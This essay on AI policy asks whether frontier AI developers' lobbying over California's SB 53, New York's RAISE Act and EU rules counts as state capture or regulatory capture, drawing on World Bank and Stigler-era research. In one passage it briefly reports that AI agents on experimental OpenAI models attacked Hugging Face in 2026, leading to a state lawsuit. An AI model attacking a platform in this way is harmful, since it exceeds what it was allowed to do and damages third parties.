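# State Capture or Regulatory Capture: How to Describe AI Developers' Lobbying over the Rules That Govern Them

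## How AI rules are made and enforced, and where lobbying enters

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on the most capable AI models since 2024, and the US Congress is considering several more. The companies that build these models meet legislators, propose amendments, answer consultations, send staff to standards committees and spend money on elections. This may be state capture or regulatory capture, two concepts from political economy. State capture, a World Bank concept from 2000, means that private interests shape a state's laws for their own benefit, in the original definition by secretly paying officials. Regulatory capture means that an industry turns its own regulation away from the public interest. The companies' activity may also be ordinary lobbying, which neither term describes.

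The choice of term matters because each implies a different wrong and a different remedy. If the wrong is bribery, the remedy is prosecution and rules that expose payments. If an industry has shaped the rules in its favour by lawful means, prosecutors have nothing to charge, and reform has to change who drafts the rules and how much independent expertise the state can afford. If the activity is ordinary lobbying, people who dislike the outcome can organise and lobby harder.

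A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and California chose computing power. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous year, and most of the law's obligations fall on companies of that size. The EU's default threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and its regulator may also consider other measures, such as how many users a model has.

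### The stages of a rule

A rule starts with agenda-setting, when someone with power decides that a problem needs a law. Legislators then write a statute. Statutes leave gaps, and many authorise an agency to fill them with delegated rules, which bind companies as the statute does. Codes of practice and technical standards sit below these and describe in detail how a company can comply. Guidance sets out how the authority interprets the rule and formally adds no new duty. Enforcement covers supervision, investigation, lawsuits and penalties.

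| Stage | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in the EU | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Legislators, governors, the president | The Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes nearly all laws | Brief officials, give evidence to expert groups, set an example by voluntary practice |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature; the president or governor signs or vetoes | The Parliament and the Council of national ministers | Testify, offer amendments, ask for a veto |
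| Delegated rule | The agency that the statute names | The Commission | File comments, challenge the rule in court |
| Code or standard | The National Institute of Standards and Technology; private and international standards bodies | Independent experts convened by the Commission's AI Office; the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Send staff to drafting groups, comment on drafts |
| Guidance | Agencies | The Commission and its AI Office | Ask for a favourable reading |
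| Enforcement | Agencies, attorneys general, courts | The AI Office for general-purpose models; the EU's Court of Justice | Negotiate, litigate, supply or withhold information |

Lobbying means trying to influence an official's decision by contacting the official or their staff, for example by meeting with them, sending a letter or suggesting bill text. It can happen at every stage in the table.

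Election spending is meant to influence who holds office. In the United States, it is done mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A company or its executives can fund a super PAC years before a particular bill comes to a vote.

### What the three laws require

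California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly the risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

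New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027. The amended State Senate bill repeats California's framework duty almost word for word, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and makes large frontier developers pay for the office that will supervise them.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

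### One duty, from bill to penalty

Publishing a safety framework was a company practice before it was a legal duty. According to the legislative findings in SB 53, the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", and uneven reporting was the reason to make them compulsory. A company's first chance to influence the rules therefore comes before there is any bill, because its voluntary practice may become the template for the law.

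In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training began, outside audits and a new state board with power to update the law's scope. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its final report of June 2025, the group stressed transparency. Wiener then amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish their safety protocols, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The state Senate had already passed the bill on 28 May, according to the dates in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), so he added its central duty halfway through the legislative process. Both the veto decision and the expert group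 gave companies a chance to make their case outside the legislature.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its bill analysis *SB 53*, listed the changes that lawmakers had made by September "to address opposition concerns". They had dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies probably have the most to gain from this kind of committee negotiation, because a clause removed there never reaches a regulator. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

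Under the duty that survived, the company largely decides what it must do. Its framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models, but the law does not set the thresholds. A developer may change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and it may redact trade secrets. Because a developer faces a penalty for breaking its own framework, a cautious company has some reason to promise little.

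Both state laws require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", without naming any. Companies that help write such standards therefore also help decide what a respectable framework contains. Standards and codes matter more in the EU, where the AI Act does not mention a safety framework. The duty to write one and give it to the AI Office comes from a July 2025 code of practice, which developers may sign as one way to show that they comply with the Act.

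California and New York differ in how much rulemaking power they give agencies. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Lawmakers removed that power and told the Department of Technology to recommend new definitions to them each year, after hearing from industry, academics and others. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules "as needed", a contrast that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A company that wants to change the framework duty will usually need a new bill in California, while in New York it can also lobby the department.

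New York's law also shows that bargaining can continue after a governor signs a bill. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version, which she had negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026; both dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

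The process can end in a penalty. In California, only the Attorney General can seek one, in a civil suit, for up to $1 million per violation. A company can still affect the result at this stage through what it tells investigators, offers in settlement and argues in court.

A current case illustrates this, though it does not rest on the framework duty. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation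 by handing over little beyond public material. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both decades older than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change the company's conduct. General laws like these can apply to a frontier developer even if all its lobbying over the AI statutes has succeeded.

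### Preemption

A company that dislikes a state's rule can also ask the federal government to preempt it, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. States can preempt local rules too. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

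President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so lobbyists who want state laws overridden have more to gain from an act of Congress. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September.

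A federal law can preempt state AI rules and still impose rules of its own. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also forbid states for three years to make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A later Senate draft, reported in September, would go further on both preemption and regulation. It would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress passed the House version, California probably could not enforce SB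 53's framework duty for three years, even though the law's text would stay the same.

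## The case for calling it state capture

A company that lobbies Congress to preempt state AI laws is trying to decide which rules will exist. In the late 1990s, researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) studied firms with the same aim in former Soviet bloc countries, which were rewriting their laws after communism. Some of these firms paid politicians to write the new laws in their favour, and the researchers called this state capture. The case for applying the term to frontier developers is that AI law is at a similar stage, and that what a firm does with its influence matters more than how it gained that influence.

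### What the World Bank authors meant

Joel Hellman of the EBRD and Daniel Kaufmann of the World Bank had come across firms that were more powerful than the officials they dealt with. The familiar image of corruption, they write in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, is of a bureaucrat who extorts bribes from defenceless firms. To describe the powerful firms, *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann 2000) separated state capture from two other relationships between firms and the state, influence and administrative corruption. The three differ in whether the firm is trying to shape new rules or to bend the way officials apply existing ones, and in whether it privately pays an official.

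| Relationship | What the firm tries to affect | Private payment to an official? | Who should gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capture | The formation of laws and rules | Yes | The firm and the official share the gain |
| Influence | The formation of laws and rules | No | The firm |
| Administrative corruption | The implementation of existing rules | Yes | The official |

Paying a legislator for a vote on a bill is state capture, whereas paying a police officer to overlook a traffic offence is administrative corruption. Paying a politician a large bribe to exempt one firm from a regulation is also administrative corruption. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann explained to South Africa's judicial inquiry into state capture that the distinction does not depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official. A firm has influence if ministers listen to it because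 it is large, is partly state-owned or has dealt with them for years.

The two questions also allow a fourth combination, in which a firm influences how a rule is implemented without paying anyone. This combination has no name in the 2000 paper, but it corresponds to what writers on regulatory capture call agency capture.

Under the narrow definition, state capture occurs when a firm shapes the formation of laws and rules through "illicit and non-transparent" private payments to officials. Hellman and colleagues based the concept on regulatory capture, but added the payment to draw a sharper line between corruption and influence. They noted that regulation can favour an industry for reasons unrelated to corruption, for example because the industry knows more than the regulator. The payment is therefore the main difference between state capture and regulatory capture, which had covered the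 making of rules since the economist George Stigler's work of 1971. State capture differs from administrative corruption because it concerns how rules are made rather than how they are implemented.

Under the narrow definition, lobbying over SB 53 counts as influence unless a developer privately paid an official. Anyone who wants to call it state capture has to show such a payment or give a good reason for dropping the condition.

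### The 1999 survey

The concept attracted more attention because it came with survey data. Between June and August 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the EBRD visited nearly 4,000 firms in 22 transition countries and spoke to owners or senior managers. They covered 125 to 150 firms in most countries and more in Poland, Ukraine and Russia.

The interviewers asked managers how much six kinds of corruption had affected their own businesses: the sale of parliamentary votes, the sale of presidential decrees, the mishandling of funds by the central bank, the sale of court decisions in criminal cases, the sale of court decisions in commercial cases, and illicit contributions to parties and election campaigns. Managers could report no impact, a minor impact, a significant impact or a very significant one. For each kind of corruption, the researchers calculated the share of managers who reported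 a significant or very significant impact. A country's capture index was the simple average of its six shares.

Latvia shows how this works. The country table in the Spanish translation of the paper, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2001), *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, gives these shares of Latvian managers who reported a significant impact:

| Parliamentary votes | Presidential decrees | Central bank | Criminal courts | Commercial courts | Party finance | Index |
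|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 8% | 21% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The six shares average about 30%, which put Latvia in the high-capture group, although its managers had few complaints about the central bank. Across the 22 countries, the index ran from 6% in Uzbekistan to 41% in Azerbaijan, with an average of 20%.

A low score did not imply good government. Uzbekistan and Belarus probably scored low because they had authoritarian regimes and small private sectors, so few private firms could capture the state. The index also depends on managers' beliefs about other firms' bribes, and the authors accepted that this made it less reliable than questions about a firm's own conduct. They included the courts, which mostly apply laws, arguing that courts in a new legal system also help to form the law. Leaving out the courts and the central bank hardly changed the ranking of countries. Even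 so, the first index of state capture already included some institutions on the border between making and implementing rules.

Interviewers also asked about the firm's own behaviour. The researchers classed a firm as a captor if it reported private payments to officials to influence the content of laws, decrees or regulations. In the average country, 9% of firms were captors. Interviewers separately asked, without mentioning payments, how much influence the firm had over the content of new rules, and 7% of firms in the average country qualified as influential. Only 21 of the 343 captor and influential firms were both, and Hellman and colleagues concluded that capture and influence were alternative strategies.

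Firms benefited from capture only where it was common. In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, according to Hellman and Kaufmann, but in low-capture countries they did worse. Captors in high-capture countries were also more than five times as likely as other firms there to have seen their property rights become more secure, so in effect they had privately bought a protection that the state was supposed to give everyone.

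State capture harmed other firms. Hellman and colleagues estimated that a capture economy reduced the enterprise sector's growth by about ten percentage points over three years. The average firm had less secure property rights in a high-capture country than elsewhere. Civil liberties seemed to offer some protection. They calculated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the extent of capture by 15 to 30 percentage points, a large effect on an index whose highest value was 41.

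The results for firms are more convincing than the results for countries, because the comparison of captors with other firms allowed for differences between countries. A comparison of 22 countries at one moment cannot easily show whether capture slowed growth or whether slow reform caused both capture and slow growth. The survey still gives a usable picture of the harm, in which a few firms gain a lot and everyone else loses more. To show the same harm in AI, a researcher would have to find that frontier developers gain from the rules and that rivals, customers or the public lose more. SB 53 does not obviously hurt smaller rivals, since most of its duties fall on the largest developers. If anyone loses, it is more likely to be the public, which gets weaker protection than lawmakers first proposed.

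### Captors and influential firms

The survey also found, unexpectedly, that captors tended to be new private firms, while old, well-connected companies had influence and did not need to pay for laws. The table shows how several traits affected the chance that a firm was a captor or influential, with the other traits and the country held constant.

| Trait of the firm | Chance of being a captor | Chance of being influential |
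|---|---|---|
| Large | Higher | Higher |
| New, with no state-owned predecessor | Higher | Lower |
| Insecure property rights three years earlier | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Market power | No clear effect | Higher |
| Can turn to another official if one breaks the rules | Lower | Higher |

Hellman and colleagues explain the pattern as a response to unfair competition. A new firm faced incumbents with connections in the ministries and could not rely on the courts to protect its contracts, so it bought protection. New firms with weak property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms whose rights were better protected.

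Frontier developers look more like the influential firms. They are large, several have considerable market power, and they have ready access to officials. If one agency treats them badly, they can complain to another or go to court. Google and Meta were among the world's largest companies long before legislators took up frontier AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are younger, all founded since 2015, but their youth matters little here. The survey defined a new firm as one without a state-owned predecessor, which in the post-communist world set it apart from the old factories with ties to the ministries. No leading American developer has a state-owned predecessor, so this trait does not distinguish between them. Insecure property rights may be a closer parallel. Developers have built their products partly on copyrighted text and images, and their right to do so is still disputed in many countries.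 This gives them a strong reason to seek a favourable law, but they can do so openly, which the captor firms of 1999 usually could not.

The mismatch does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, in high-capture countries, 31% of captors had opened a new plant, against 21% of firms that were neither captors nor influential, and captors also developed new products more often, so a firm can be innovative and still be a captor. Second, the survey covered mostly small and medium-sized firms and included few of the giant business groups owned by so-called oligarchs. Hellman and colleagues described the captors they found as embryonic oligarchs. A survey that included more of the giant groups might have found captors who were also powerful incumbents.

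The study found that influential firms also grew faster than others, and that the private gains from both capture and influence seemed to come at the expense of the remaining firms, especially in high-capture countries. Classifying AI lobbying as influence therefore means only that it is not corruption as the study defines it, and it may still do the same kind of damage.

### How the definition widened

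Kaufmann later argued that the law was a poor guide to what counts as corruption. In *Legal Corruption* (2011), he and the economist Pedro Vicente modelled a political elite that can enrich itself in different ways. If voters cannot hold the elite to account, it takes bribes openly. If voters can punish it, the elite spends resources on arrangements that look legitimate but serve the same end, and this is legal corruption. The elite gives up corruption altogether only where voters cannot be deceived. In this model, a fall in bribery may mean that corruption has become more sophisticated.

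Hellman and Kaufmann applied this idea to state capture in their evidence to the South African inquiry. They wrote that what the law permits is "a decision variable of the elite in power", and gave lobbying, campaign finance and the regulation of finance as examples. If a captured legislature has legalised the means of capture, a definition that counts only illegal means lets the captors exempt themselves. This is the best reason to stop requiring an illicit payment. In the case of AI, super PACs may lawfully spend money to defeat a legislator who sponsors an AI bill. The narrow definition excludes this spending because the survey asked about illicit contributions. Kaufmann and Vicente would treat its legality as part of what needs explaining.

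Evidence from richer countries encouraged the change. In 2004, the World Economic Forum asked company executives in 104 countries about state capture. In many of the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), executives reported little everyday bribery but a good deal of capture once the quasi-legal forms were included. Hellman and Kaufmann contrasted the United States, among others, with the Scandinavian countries, which did well on both. These are again the opinions of executives, who may disagree about what undue influence is.

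The World Bank dropped the payment condition in its *World Development Report 2017*. The report's broad definition covers private actors who use any form of power, including control over resources and threats of violence, to shape policies or their implementation for a narrow interest. Lawful lobbying can now qualify as state capture, and so can pressure on the officials who apply a rule, which the 2000 paper had treated separately. This definition overlaps heavily with regulatory capture, and the Bank's own vocabulary reflects the overlap. Fiebelkorn's *State Capture Analysis* (2019), a review of ways to measure state capture, has a subtitle that refers to "regulatory abuse by business-state relationships".

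Other scholars widened the concept from the shaping of particular laws to control over institutions. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *State Capture and Inequality* (2021) describes narrow groups that "take control of the institutions and processes that make public policy" and shut out the rest of the public. In 2023 the political scientist Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett divided such control into three pillars: shaping the constitution, laws and policies; controlling implementation, for example by choosing who gets public posts and contracts; and disabling the bodies that could stop the captors, such as courts, auditors and independent media.

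South Africa helped spread this wider usage. Its inquiry examined allegations that the Gupta family, who owned a business empire, had gained power over ministerial appointments and state-owned companies under President Jacob Zuma. A deputy finance minister said the family had offered him the finance ministry, which the Guptas denied. Such an allegation concerns who runs the state and need not involve a particular bill.

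Ismail (2025) finds that people now generally understand state capture as high-level corruption in which the executive branch colludes closely with a small group of wealthy businesspeople. Kaufmann, in *State Capture Matters*, recalls that the original work on state capture focused on powerful outsiders, but his 2024 index of 172 countries also allows for captors who hold public office.

The literature therefore offers two broad concepts, and whether AI developers' lobbying counts as state capture depends on which one a critic uses. Under the 2017 definition, a critic needs to show that developers used their power to shape a rule for a narrow interest. The removal of independent audits from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" is at least a plausible example. Under the definitions that require control or collusion, winning one concession from a committee is far too little. A critic who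 makes the charge under the 2017 definition but implies that it is as serious as control or collusion is being unfair to the companies.

Even the first definition needs a limit. If successful lobbying for one's own benefit counts as state capture, then trade unions, farmers and hospitals have captured the state many times. The limit has to come from the words "narrow interest", which are hard to apply. For example, a developer that asks for a clearer definition of a safety incident may help itself, its competitors and the regulator at once.

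### Two tests that do not hold up

Popular summaries of state capture often also require that the influence is never overt and that the captor can be sure of the result. Either requirement would make it hard to apply the term to frontier developers, which often lobby in public and have to compromise.

The first test appears to rest on the words "illicit and non-transparent" in the narrow definition. Those words describe the payment, but the influence it buys may be obvious. In Latvia, almost half the managers said the sale of presidential decrees had significantly affected their business, so it can hardly have been a secret. Hellman and Kaufmann open their article with Vladimir Putin's remark to Russia's leading businessmen in July 2000 that they had themselves formed "this very state". If legal corruption also counts, the payments need not be hidden either, because companies disclose much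 of their lobbying and campaign spending.

The second test has no apparent source in the World Bank's work. The definitions in the 2000 paper do not mention certainty, and neither does Hellman and Kaufmann's long account for the South African inquiry. *Anticorruption in Transition*, a longer World Bank report from 2000, defines state capture by the private benefits that officials receive and sets no condition on how certain the result must be.

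In the founding research, however, state capture does not depend on success. Hellman and Kaufmann define it as "the efforts of individuals or firms" to shape laws by illicit means. The researchers classed a firm as a captor if it had paid to influence a rule, whether or not it got the rule it wanted. In low-capture countries, captors did worse than other firms.

A law is a more lasting gain than a favour. An official who takes a bribe to ignore a rule may demand another next year, but a firm that has rewritten the rule can rely on it until someone changes the law. This difference may have led to the idea that a firm must know the result in advance to count as a captor. That does not follow, because the rule is reliable only once the firm has succeeded in rewriting it.

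### AI law as a transition economy

The first similarity is timing. Hellman and Kaufmann thought post-communist countries were especially vulnerable to state capture because they were redistributing property and "redrafting the basic rules of the game" at the same time. A firm that obtained a favourable law in those years could expect to profit from it for decades.

AI law is also new. Legislators have had to decide for the first time who is a frontier developer, which risks count as catastrophic, what a safety framework must contain and who may check it. They had wide discretion, as the tenfold difference between California's and the EU's computing thresholds suggests. Later rules will probably reuse these definitions, as New York reused much of California's text. A developer that gets a definition changed now may therefore benefit in several jurisdictions and for a long time. It would gain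 much less from a lenient decision in a single enforcement case.

People who gain an early advantage can also use it to protect their position. Hellman described this in 1998 as a "partial reform equilibrium". Many post-communist governments opened markets and sold state companies before they had built the institutions that make a market competitive. A few people made fortunes in the half-reformed economy. On his account, these early winners became the main opponents of further reform, because they had the money to block it and a competitive market would have ended their profits.

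In an AI version, legislators would pass a light transparency law that the largest developers could easily satisfy because they already publish safety frameworks. The developers would then argue that the subject is settled and oppose audits, licences or stricter liability. Federal preemption would make their position much safer, and the House draft of June 2026 would provide it for three years.

Lock-in is harder to show outside preemption. Legislators can amend an AI statute far more easily than a government can take back an oil company it has sold. New York amended the RAISE Act within months, although the amendments lowered the penalties, and California is due to review its definitions every year. A developer's advantage from a weak safety law also lasts only as long as the law does, whereas the post-communist winners owned assets that kept producing income whatever parliament did next.

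The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case in one respect, and it does not imply that any capture must be slight. Hellman and colleagues warned that a single powerful monopoly could capture a state more thoroughly than many weaker firms competing for officials' favour, so they measured the effect on other firms as well as the number of captors.

Frontier developers also have information that legislators need. They can test unreleased models and see how customers use the released ones, and they employ many of the people who can interpret the results. A legislator who wants to know whether a proposed threshold makes sense may find few experts who have never worked for a developer or taken money from one. A company in this position can shape a law through advice alone.

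However, the point about expertise supports the charge of regulatory capture at least as well as that of state capture. Hellman and colleagues named superior knowledge as one of the factors that can lead regulation to favour an industry without corruption, and they gave it as a reason for distinguishing regulatory capture from state capture. A critic can still use the point to argue for state capture under the broad definition of 2017, which covers any form of power.

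The analogy is weakest on the condition of the state. Post-communist governments were rebuilding their courts, property law, central banks and party systems all at once, and a firm could buy influence in a body that had hardly begun to work. California and the EU are writing rules for one industry within long-established legal systems. California's suit against OpenAI, for instance, relies on general laws that no AI company helped to write. The United States and the EU also have freer media and more competitive elections than most of the high-capture countries of 1999 had, and the survey suggests that such freedoms reduce capture. Even so, executives in rich democracies reported a good deal of undue influence in the 2004 results.

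In AI policy, accusations of state capture are less common than accusations of regulatory capture. The most prominent one against the head of an AI company concerns Elon Musk, who founded xAI and in 2025 led a cost-cutting drive inside President Trump's administration. Critics of the president have described Musk's position as state capture. The accusation fits the later definitions fairly well because it concerns a businessman's power inside the executive branch. The term is harder to apply to companies that propose amendments to a safety bill from outside government.

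### Remedies

Hellman and Kaufmann treat state capture as a failure of institutions, so their proposals are meant to prevent it. They made no recommendations about prosecution to the South African inquiry, and they observed that prosecutions without institutional reform had been less successful. The implied remedy is therefore closer to the remedies for regulatory capture than the word "bribery" suggests.

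Their central proposal is competition, in politics as well as in the economy. Capture was rarer in countries with stronger civil liberties, and post-communist countries with more frequent changes of government made more progress towards a market economy. A firm finds it harder to dominate a legislature if rival firms, small businesses and citizens' groups can also make their case to it. Hellman and colleagues had already advised governments to steer firms towards more legitimate kinds of influence, with greater transparency and political accountability. A developer that publishes its proposed amendments and argues for them at a hearing is doing roughly what this advice was meant to encourage.

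For AI, this proposal would mean consulting more groups while the rules are being written. A legislature could invite smaller developers, independent researchers and people affected by AI systems to comment before a committee negotiates amendments. Competition policy could also help by reducing the market power of the largest developers. More competitors would not guarantee stricter rules, however, because a larger number of developers may be just as united in opposing audits.

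The submission's proposals on political finance include public funding that helps parties and candidates without close ties to business, a ban on anonymous contributions, and limits on corporate contributions and campaign spending. Several of these would be hard to introduce in the United States, where the Supreme Court has treated independent political spending as protected speech since 1976 and extended that protection to companies in 2010. Fuller and faster disclosure of who funds super PACs is more realistic. It would let voters see the interest behind an advertisement, though it would not reduce the spending.

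Much of the rest concerns transparency and conflicts of interest. Officials would disclose their financial interests, withdraw from decisions that affect those interests, and wait for a period before taking a job in the industry they had supervised. An independent body would enforce these duties. Such rules could apply with little change to legislators who own shares in AI companies and to staff who move between a developer and the agency that supervises it. Hellman and Kaufmann also recommend open competition for public contracts, which matters to developers that sell models to the governments that regulate them.

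The submission gives much less attention to the state's own technical knowledge. It suggests independent technical panels to review public contracts and calls for reforms suited to each industry, but it mainly targets money and personal ties, which were the obvious targets in countries where firms bought decrees. Stricter rules on payments and campaign finance would do little to help a legislature that has to ask a frontier developer whether a safety test works.

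## The case that regulatory capture already covers rule-making

Economists were describing industries that shape their own rules almost thirty years before the World Bank's 1999 survey. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Legislators settle much of a rule's design when they draft the statute. A frontier developer that bargains over a bill's text is therefore doing something that writers on regulatory capture have studied for half a century, and its lobbying doesn't need a different term merely because the law is unfinished.

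Many people nevertheless associate capture with agencies that have become lenient towards the firms they supervise. This idea predates Stigler's article. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president in a letter not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission enforcing it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) recount in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein drew on this letter in the 1950s. Olney expected the railroads to benefit from the way the commission applied an existing law, whereas Stigler asked how industries obtain favourable laws in the first place. Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes, but later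 writers attached it to his theory.

### How an industry acquires a rule

Stigler began with the state's power to coerce people, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. He expected powerful industries to prefer rules to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. One of his examples was limits on oil imports, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive.

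The public often fails to stop such an arrangement because each person has little to gain by fighting it. Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million to each of five firms and would cost 200 million people $5 each. The public would lose $1 billion, twice what the firms would gain, yet only the firms have a good reason to fight. A firm that can raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points gains $10 million on average, so it does well to spend $5 million on lobbyists. A citizen who could lower that chance by ten points would save 50 cents on average. Opponents could match one firm's $5 million with two and a half cents from each person, but collecting the money would cost more than it brought in.

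ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler added that people cannot vote separately on every rule, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and an industry can deal with those representatives directly. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected the oil quotas.

Stigler tested part of the theory on state weight limits for trucks. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. He found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel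 trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Carpenter and Moss point out that state legislatures passed most of these weight limits. Legislatures also passed most of the occupational licensing laws that Stigler studied, so his standard examples of capture concern lawmaking.

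Stigler did overstate his case in claiming that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule", a claim that a critique in ProMarket singles out. The public sometimes wins. In 1980, after the national press reported on the contamination at Love Canal, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections. Moss and Carpenter cite this case in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, along with the work of political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers and other scattered groups organise far better than the theory predicts. Frontier AI has the structure that worried Stigler, with a handful of developers on one side and a risk spread thinly over everyone on the other. That structure makes capture more likely, but it doesn't prove that any particular rule is captured.

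### What the definitions cover

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in *Regulatory Capture* (2006), defines the term in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Lobbying over an AI bill fits only the broad sense, since the frontier developers are not the kind of monopolies that utility regulators supervise. But the broad sense also includes lobbying that improves a law, so meeting that definition is not enough to support an accusation.

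Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, so one favourable amendment is not enough. The definition covers regulation "in law or application", so capture can occur in a legislature or in the agency that applies the law. Carpenter and Moss call these legislative and administrative capture, which correspond to statutory capture and agency capture. They do not limit the means a firm may use, which include making campaign contributions, threatening to sue, and dealing with officials for so long that they come to see the industry's problems as it does. Because no bribe is necessary, the definition can include what the World Bank's researchers classed as influence.

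Hellman and Kaufmann also place regulatory capture at the stage when rules are made. They told the South African inquiry that it was "limited to the formation of regulatory rules that directly affected industry". They distinguish state capture by the illicit payment and by its scope, which extends to laws and policies "that shaped the very contours of the state". Their account therefore conflicts with the common claim that state capture concerns making rules while regulatory capture concerns enforcing them. If anything, they describe regulatory capture too narrowly, because they leave out the agencies that Huntington and Bernstein wrote about. A statute on frontier models is a regulatory rule that directly affects one industry, so on Hellman and Kaufmann's account, lobbying over it belongs with regulatory capture unless the developers are also reshaping much more of the state.

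Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture by whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Their later chapter expresses this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ η. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* < η, and weak if the regulation still reaches the minimum. If a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and η is zero, capture is weak as long as the loss it causes is no more than 60.

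This distinction affects what a critic of an AI law should ask for. If SB 53 would have been better with independent audits but still does more good than harm without them, any capture is weak, and the sensible response is to keep the law and restore the audits. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst.

### The evidence an accusation needs

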